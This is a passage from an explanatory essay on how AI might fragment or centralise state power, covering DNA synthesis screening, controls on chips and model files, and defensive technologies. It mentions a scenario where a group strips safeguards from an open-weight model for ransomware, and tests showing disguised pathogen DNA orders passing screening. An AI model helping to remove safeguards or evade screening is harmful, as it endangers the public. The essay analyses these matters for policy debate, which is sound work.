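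Timothy Heath, the lead author, gave the reasons in *Not-So-Great Powers*, published in The National Interest. From the 1970s, rich countries lost industry, growth slowed and inequality rose, which eroded the support their governments had won in better times. He thought these trends would matter more than any particular weapon. If he is right, small attackers are exploiting the weakness of states more than causing it, and better defences against drones would not restore trust in government.

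Heath also concluded that the United States and China are too weak internally to fight a total war. The war in Ukraine is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, though it does not disprove it. Russia and Ukraine are both poorer than the United States and have serious corruption, yet they have sustained an industrial-scale war since 2022.

### AI and Leviathan

The most detailed account of how AI might break up a state is the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond. Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. Hammond imagines cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, line their homes and underwear with lead, or create a powerful agency to inspect everybody's glasses. He thinks AI will force similar choices on everyone, even if only a few people abuse it.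 In the same way, many shared spaces ban peanuts because of an allergy that affects fewer than 2 per cent of Americans.

Hammond places liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between an AI-run police state and political collapse. In the United States, he expects companies to take over much of the strictest monitoring, because the constitution restrains the government far more than it restrains them. For example, a suspect can refuse to answer the police, but an airport, employer or housing estate can require a face scan for entry.

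The third Foundation for American Innovation essay gives a year-by-year scenario of this breakup, assuming the American government changes little or not at all. In the early 2030s, income shifts from wages to capital, AI accountants make tax affairs too complicated to audit, and revenue falls. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so people turn to private arbitration. A few years later, neighbourhoods buy drones and link their doorbell cameras into private surveillance networks. After 2040, many cities turn themselves into companies. They scan every vehicle at the gate, log its passengers and test the sewage for engineered germs, while militias rob people in the countryside.

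Hammond cites the taxi trade as a precedent. In about five years, ride-hailing apps cut taxis' share of trips in New York from roughly 90 per cent to 10, and customer ratings took over some of the work of the city's regulators. But New York later capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers, so the government did catch up with the new technology, though slowly. A government can also lose control of taxis without coming close to losing control of violence.

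Some evidence suggests that governments will be slow to use the new tools themselves. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a trial in which software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. The paper borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving officials too much power over citizens or private groups too much power to ignore officials.

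Two newer exercises vary the AI itself. In "Decentralised mayhem", one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a group strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027. Criminals then use it to attack companies and city governments with ransomware. The scenario assumed that AI progress would level off in 2026, which did not happen. Agents were already helping every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated that year. The rest of the story does not depend much on the date.

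*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa with about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. Its five scenarios for 2030 differ in how capable AI becomes, whether people can control it and how many developers are in the lead. The main danger is misuse by rogue actors if AI stalls near its 2025 level, but "global tyranny" if a single developer controls an AI far more capable than humanity. AI could therefore help small attackers at first and later leave one power in charge.

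### The case for many authorities

People who favour decentralisation often start from the danger Caplan described, a single authority with no free countries outside it. If 100 governments each ran a 1 per cent yearly risk of a permanent takeover, about 40 would fall within 50 years. The chance of all 100 falling would be practically zero, provided that one takeover did not lead to another. The average person would be as likely to end up under a tyrant as if a single world government ran the same risk, but some countries would stay free.

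When there are many authorities, they can also try different methods. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision overlap and each does what suits its size. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces. Small forces patrolled their neighbourhoods at least as well as large departments did in similar areas, while services such as crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. This supports having police forces of several sizes. It is weaker evidence for doing without a central government, because all of these forces could rely on state courts and the FBI.

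The investor Balaji Srinivasan went much further in *The Network State* (2022), proposing that an online community with a shared purpose should raise money, buy land in several countries and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. Because members join voluntarily and can leave, its leaders would have to govern well enough to keep them. No such community has yet won recognition as a state.

Próspera, a private town on the Honduran island of Roatán, is one of the closest attempts at the kind of zone described in "Nonstate World". It wrote many of its own rules under a 2013 law. Honduras's congress repealed the law in 2022, and its supreme court struck it down in 2024. Próspera's owners claimed almost $11 billion in compensation from Honduras through an arbitration system that states had created by treaty. The town therefore relied on states both for its legal basis and for the means to defend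 it.

In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond doubts that a patchwork of voluntary jurisdictions could last. Stronger neighbours could conquer them, so they would merge, adopt common laws and sign treaties until they had rebuilt something like today's states. Hammond assumes, as Tilly did, that size is an advantage in war. A town that could deter an army with drones or biological weapons might survive alone, but it could also threaten everyone else.

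The right to leave is little use to someone no other community will admit. In "Hack Attack", no community wants more people, especially poor ones. But a bad enough state may be worse than none. The economist Peter Leeson argued in 2007 that most measures of welfare in Somalia were better in the early 2000s than in the last years of the dictatorship that fell in 1991. His comparison leaves out the war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed perhaps a quarter of a million people.

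### Weakest links and best shots

How well many separate communities can protect themselves depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a shared good simply add up. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n communities, the protection that everyone receives is:

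- x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, if efforts add up
- the smallest of x₁ to xₙ, for a weakest-link good
- the largest of x₁ to xₙ, for a best-shot good

If each landowner on a low island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest point. By contrast, when several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, only one of them needs to hit it.

Containing a contagious pathogen is close to a weakest-link good. Suppose 100 communities each have a 0.01 per cent chance of releasing one in a given year. The total risk is about 1 per cent, whether the communities govern themselves or one government rules them all with the same care. If one community becomes a hundred times as careless, the total rises to about 2 per cent. Even if the other 99 eliminated their risk, the careless community's 1 per cent would remain. The number of communities matters less than the differences between them.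 Fragmentation makes careless outliers more likely and leaves nobody with the authority to correct them. An attacker can also work wherever the rules are loosest.

A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good. If 20 independent teams each have a 20 per cent chance of producing one in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent. A single central team would have to be extraordinarily good to match that. But one vaccine can serve everyone only if its owners share it and someone delivers it. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccination campaigns began, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

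*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested how people behave under these rules. In theory, people should rely on others least when the good is weakest-link, because anyone who does less than the rest lowers the result for themselves as well, and most when it is best-shot, because each hopes that someone else will provide the good. The experiments agreed with the theory. This is encouraging for containing disease among communities that want to do so and can afford it, but it doesn't help with a cult that wants an epidemic.

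Richer communities can pay to strengthen poorer ones. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign against smallpox, which ended the disease without a world government. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could work with the vaccinators. In 2013 Somalia had a large polio outbreak, and the militant group al-Shabaab kept vaccinators out of the areas it held.

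Many cross-border problems are less extreme. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes "weaker-link" goods, where the lowest contribution matters most but the others still count. Disease control is often like this once an outbreak has begun, because a community with good hospitals and clean indoor air will suffer less even if its neighbour has neither.

### Order inside some blocs and disorder between them

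The future may well combine both extremes. The New Atlantis essay describes a possible split between strong and weak states, in which the weak ones become grey zones where companies backed by a great power or warlords with drones provide whatever security exists. Something like this has already happened in the Central African Republic, where mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group guarded the president from 2018 and firms linked to the group gained rights to gold and timber.

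In Hammond's version, the world consists of police states, failed states and a few open societies with capable digital governments. Strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours, which might make the grey zones temporary. But conquering a failed state may be much easier than governing it. Heath points to Afghanistan, where the best-equipped army in history could not make up for a weak government and a divided society.

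Like partial surveillance, a mixed world would protect much better against bombs than against disease. Suppose the blocs contained 60 per cent of the people able to start an epidemic and reduced the risk from them by 90 per cent. The worldwide risk would fall by only 54 per cent, even if no attacker moved to an unmonitored country. The blocs would therefore have a strong reason to intervene abroad, either by helping weak states to police themselves or by policing them directly.

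Disorder often creates support for strict control. In "Decentralised mayhem", the United States, the European Union and China ban the open release of large models, and the EU sets up a cyber police force with powers across its member states. In the National Intelligence Council's scenario of rising inequality, Western governments frightened by well-armed insurgents join China and Russia in restricting the internet. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the Chinese Communist Party's monitoring of society partly to a fear of chaos (*luàn*) reinforced by the 1989 protests and the Soviet collapse.

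El Salvador has gone from disorder to strict control in a few years. Gangs had long ruled many neighbourhoods and taxed businesses. In March 2022, after a wave of killings, President Nayib Bukele's government declared a state of emergency, and it has since jailed more than one in a hundred Salvadorans, many with little evidence against them. The official murder rate, which was already falling, dropped from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to 1.9 in 2024. Voters re-elected Bukele that year by a huge margin, although the constitution had barred consecutive terms, and in 2025 the legislature abolished term limits.

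Strict control can also end in disorder. Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years, banned political parties and kept the regular army weak so that it could not overthrow him. When rebels with NATO air support removed him in 2011, no national body was strong enough to take his place. Militias divided the country, and it has had rival governments for most of the time since 2014. East Germany was policed at least as thoroughly, but it went from dictatorship to an elected government within months, and West Germany was ready to provide courts, money and officials.

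## Restricting dangerous tools or strengthening defences

Governments have kept nuclear weapons away from small groups without watching everybody, mostly by guarding fissile material. Some writers want to similarly restrict the DNA, computer chips and AI models that a future attacker might need. Others expect some attackers to get around such controls, and prefer to make attacks less damaging. Both strategies are forms of deterrence by denial, meant to avoid universal surveillance and a breakdown of central authority.

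### Good and bad chokepoints

A chokepoint is a scarce input or service that an attacker needs and a few suppliers control. Enriched uranium is an unusually good one because it is hard to make and has few legitimate buyers outside the nuclear industry. Inspectors can also weigh stocks of it to check whether any is missing.

Software is hard to restrict because copying it costs almost nothing. Police who recover a stolen file cannot know how many other copies exist. Millions of people also have good reasons to use the same tools as attackers, since a program that finds security flaws is just as useful to someone who wants to fix them.

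| | Who makes it | Can a buyer copy it? | Who has an innocent use for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | A few large plants | No | The nuclear industry |
| Advanced AI chips | A handful of factories | No | Many companies and universities |
| Synthetic DNA | Many companies, and machines that fit on a laboratory bench | Yes, in living cells | Most biology laboratories |
| AI model files | A small number of developers | Yes, at almost no cost | Almost anyone |

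### Screening orders for DNA

In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think DNA makers probably took the story as a warning. That summer, seven of them formed a consortium to agree on security practices. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the genomes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

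Voluntary screening has proved easy to get past and offers very little protection. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 of them filled the order. The buyers were genuine biosecurity researchers, which may have made the fragments easier for them to obtain than for a stranger. Turning fragments into a virus also takes laboratory skill that most beginners lack.

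On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Benchtop machines that make DNA may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

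American policy on screening DNA orders does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening, and a later president could change the policy. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers called for a legal requirement in an open letter (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The European Union is considering a similar requirement in its proposed Biotech Act, while Britain has only guidance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers, which could spread screening without a treaty.

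王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that biologists who welcomed the policy also told the journal Science that it had gaps. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the influenza test, thought some of the wording was vague and that very short sequences should not be exempt. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that many benchtop machines are already in use and that biologists can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part.

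In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. Suppose four in five suppliers screened, and those that did caught nine in ten dangerous orders. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would succeed 28 per cent of the time, but a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would always succeed. Monrad and colleagues therefore want to keep buyers unsure which suppliers screen. Reporting refusals also matters, because a buyer who could try up to three suppliers without consequences would have a 63 per cent chance of success. If suppliers reported every refusal to the police, the buyer could escape notice only by succeeding at the first attempt.

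Monrad and colleagues admit that new laboratory methods and AI agents are weakening current screening, and that they themselves might one day give screening lower priority. They are already looking for other chokepoints, including contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

### Access to AI models, files and chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes denying terrorists AI chips, model files and dangerous answers from public models. It relies on several controls for each, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any single control to be perfect.

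One proposal for chips is a licence that records every sale and resale, with inspectors and sealed cameras to confirm that the chips are still where the owner says they are. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from known landmarks, and stop working if it left an approved country or failed to get periodic permission to run. The proposal's proponents think China might accept such controls for the same reason the United States wants Russia to guard its uranium. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure its nuclear material because terrorists who obtained any could have threatened Americans too.

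Hendrycks and colleagues propose security meant to stop terrorists and disgruntled employees from stealing model files, but not the best foreign intelligence services. Keeping those services out could take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They consider public release more dangerous than theft by a rival power because it permanently gives everyone the model, so they suggest an international ban on releasing the files of models that match an expert virologist's abilities.

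A company that keeps its model's files private can control what users do with the model. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate filters on questions and answers. Checking who users are makes these safeguards less of a nuisance. A virologist who proves their identity and purpose could get fuller answers than someone with a new anonymous account, and would lose access after trying to misuse them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models, so a company that skips such filters can undercut its competitors. Safeguards also sometimes fail, as they did with the missile engineers in Yemen.

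In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues this amounts to licensing in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge whether it makes anyone safer.

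On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the draft would leave those already released available to everyone, including small groups and individuals.

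### How long restriction lasts

Safeguards on a commercial model stop being an obstacle once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Late in 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average, and a year later they were still only months behind. If open-weight models also lag by three to nine months in dangerous abilities, safeguards can restrict access to those abilities for roughly that long after a company first releases a model that has them.

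Companies could lengthen the delay by keeping a model to themselves for a while, which also prevents competitors from training on its answers. Someone with only a home computer would have to wait for a smaller version, which Epoch AI's estimates suggest usually takes less than a year. Developers of open-weight models might also lengthen the delay by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. But a 30-day government review adds at most a month, unless the government uses that month to fix something.

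Chip controls could last longer because they limit who can train a powerful model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments might lose the ability to halt or slow AI development, even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A government could watch a modest number of large data centres, but it would find it much harder to watch every small cluster.

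One danger is that training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing every year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. If training a dangerous model took 10,000 chips today, it would take only 100 after about four years at the slower rate, or about 14 months at the faster one. A limit on large clusters would therefore have to become stricter every year, unless governments also restricted research into more efficient training.

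Barnett lists 15 such developments and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five concern more efficient methods, and three concern the creation or release of dangerous models. A company can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, because training spreads copies across many machines and even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Other developments are easier to reverse, such as a government's refusal to allow foreign inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites during the Cold War despite deep distrust.

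Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. Governments would track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places and have small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would not stop AI development, and they would cost far less than trying to find millions of scattered chips later. Their value depends on how dangerous current models are. In September, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models can help a skilled user do dangerous biological research. If they already can, governments may have to control who runs such models as well as who trains them.

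### The case for building defences first

Under Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, governments and funders should delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection is ready when the danger appears. The principle does not require anyone to abandon a technology permanently. A good vaccine platform, for instance, is much more useful if it arrives before cheap tools for altering viruses than after them.

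Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a political programme around a similar idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and wanted people to develop defensive technologies faster, especially those that do not put anyone in charge of everyone else. His examples include air filters, secure software and local power supplies. He argued that people in places that are easy to defend, such as the Swiss mountains, have often been able to govern themselves, whereas easy conquest rewards the most aggressive ruler. His argument extends Orwell's rule about cheap weapons to defensive technology.

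As well as arguing for stronger defences, Buterin suggested in a January 2025 follow-up that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became an emergency. This would require chips that governments could switch off together, which is close to what Hendrycks and Barnett want.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that non-proliferation requires almost every capable developer in the world to cooperate, and gets harder as training becomes cheaper. One leak would badly expose a society that relied on keeping AI away from malicious people. They prefer resilience, meaning many overlapping protections, none of which has to be perfect.

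They also doubt that an AI model is the right place to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show the model whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the same account has sent ten thousand copies with a link to a fake bank page. This argument is strong in cases of fraud and most hacking, where defenders can observe the attack as it happens, but weaker for a pathogen that spreads for two weeks before anyone notices it.

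### Clean air, software repair and interceptor drones

Ventilation is one of the better-tested defences against airborne disease. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that mechanical ventilation reduced the risk of infection by at least 74 per cent. The schools chose their own equipment, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. People have also built effective portable air cleaners from a household fan and standard filters for less than $100.

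Even so, clean air alone might not stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, half of those infections would happen in buildings with good ventilation, and ventilation prevents 74 per cent of that half. The average falls from 3 to about 1.9, so the epidemic keeps growing. To stop it, masks, testing or vaccines would have to prevent nearly half of the remaining infections, compared with two thirds of all infections without the ventilation.

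DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest to see whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. The average cost was about $152 per task, perhaps what a specialist charges for an hour or two. AI models have improved a great deal since then, but attackers can use them too.

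Ukraine has made drone defence much cheaper. Its manufacturers sell small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, while the long-range attack drones that Russia uses cost tens of thousands. If it took four interceptors at $2,500 each to destroy a $35,000 drone, the defender would spend $10,000, less than a third of what the attacker lost. In the Red Sea, by contrast, navies could spend a hundred times as much as their attackers. Ukraine's advantage might disappear against a terrorist's $500 drone, which costs less than one interceptor, and interceptors protect only the places where they are stationed. They can also depend on a private supplier, as Ukraine learned when its Starlink connections were limited in October 2026.

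### When more investment favours defence

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a few soldiers cannot guard a long border, so a small invading force can go around them. If both armies become a hundred times larger, the defenders can cover the whole border and the invaders can no longer go around them.

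Software can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance p of finding each flaw. If the defender repairs every flaw they find before it can be used, the attacker has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰. The last column of the table shows the result if the defender repairs only half the flaws they find.

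| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw, if defenders repair all they find | Attacker has a usable flaw, if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

Better AI tools would therefore make well-maintained software more dangerous for a time and then much safer, while poorly maintained software would stay dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast web browsers, which update often, with power and water systems, whose software may go unfixed for years because the systems cannot stop running or the company that wrote it no longer exists. A faster way to install fixes may help an electricity company more than a better way to find flaws.

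The cost of checking an answer also matters. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could produce and test a thousand new code-breaking methods for a few hundred dollars, because a computer can quickly check whether each one works. Defenders can test software repairs the same way. Vaccines cost more to test because their makers have to give them to people and wait for the results.

This is one reason why biology may not follow the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, and Amodei gives another. A pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and organise its delivery to a great many people. He thinks that unless they did this extremely fast, much of the harm would already be done. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks investment could let defenders keep up. He accepts that better technology might eventually favour defence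 in biology too, but until then he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

Vaccine timelines support Amodei's worry. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, compared with about 11 months for the first Covid-19 vaccines. Delivering it would take more time. If infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, one case would become about a million in 100 days. Clean air and stockpiled masks avoid much of this delay because they work against diseases nobody has seen before, so Amodei's argument applies more to vaccines than to defence in general.

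### Concentrated power and late defences

People who favour defence object that restriction gives a few companies and governments control over tools that everyone else needs. If small customers must rent computing power, the owners of large data centres decide who gets any. The Commerce Department showed that a government could take away a widely used tool within days when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026. A government could use that power to stop a disaster or to punish a company that displeased the president. Chips that need periodic permission to keep working carry the same risk, because whoever gives the permission can withhold it from a rival or an opposition party.

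Leaks make restrictions less worthwhile, because the offices, licences and monitoring equipment used to enforce a restriction remain even if it fails after six months. Some controls carry less of this risk. A DNA supplier that checks orders for smallpox sequences, for example, gains little power over its customers, most of whom would hardly notice the check.

Supporters of restriction reply that defences may come too late, and that governments tend to pay for them only after a disaster, if at all. In September 2021, with Covid-19 still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics. Congress funded only a small part of it. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, nearly 250 times the cost of the plan.

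Hendrycks and colleagues see restriction as a temporary way to gain time for building stronger defences. If safeguards on AI models gain six months but improving a country's ventilation takes five years, most of the ventilation work has to happen before a dangerous model appears. Controls on DNA and chips could gain more time, which would help if governments use it to strengthen defences.

Some programmes already combine the two strategies. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience, with DNA screening under prevention. Gronvall also called screening only one tool among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals. Unlike restrictions, such spending saves lives in natural epidemics even if nobody ever attempts an attack.

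### Suleyman's narrow path

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, tried to combine the two strategies in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He wrote that useful technologies have nearly always spread, and that nuclear weapons are only a partial exception. If AI and biotechnology also spread, small groups may cause a catastrophe. If governments try to prevent this by watching and controlling everyone, they may create a dystopia. He concluded that humanity has to find a narrow path between these outcomes and stay on it indefinitely.

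In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman used "containment" to mean the ability to monitor a technology, limit it and, if necessary, shut it down. His ten steps towards it include safety research, outside audits, international agreements and companies with motives besides profit. They also include using chokepoints such as advanced chips to slow development while the other measures catch up. No step would be enough by itself, so he meant them to reinforce one another.

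Critics often complain that the book makes a better case for the danger than for the remedies. If almost no technology has ever been contained, readers need strong evidence that the book's ten partial measures would make this time different. Suleyman answered that containment must be possible because the alternatives are so bad, but this is a reason to try rather than evidence that it will work. Critics also noted that Suleyman was running an AI start-up when the book came out, and so was helping to create the wave it describes.

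Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time for ordinary laws and defences to adapt. They see much more room for error than Suleyman does, and think drastic controls are the more likely cause of failure. Barnett, by contrast, argues that audits and agreements may not be able to contain a sufficiently dangerous model once it exists. He would therefore keep AI chips in a small number of monitored data centres, which Narayanan and Kapoor would regard as the kind of concentrated power that makes a society fragile.
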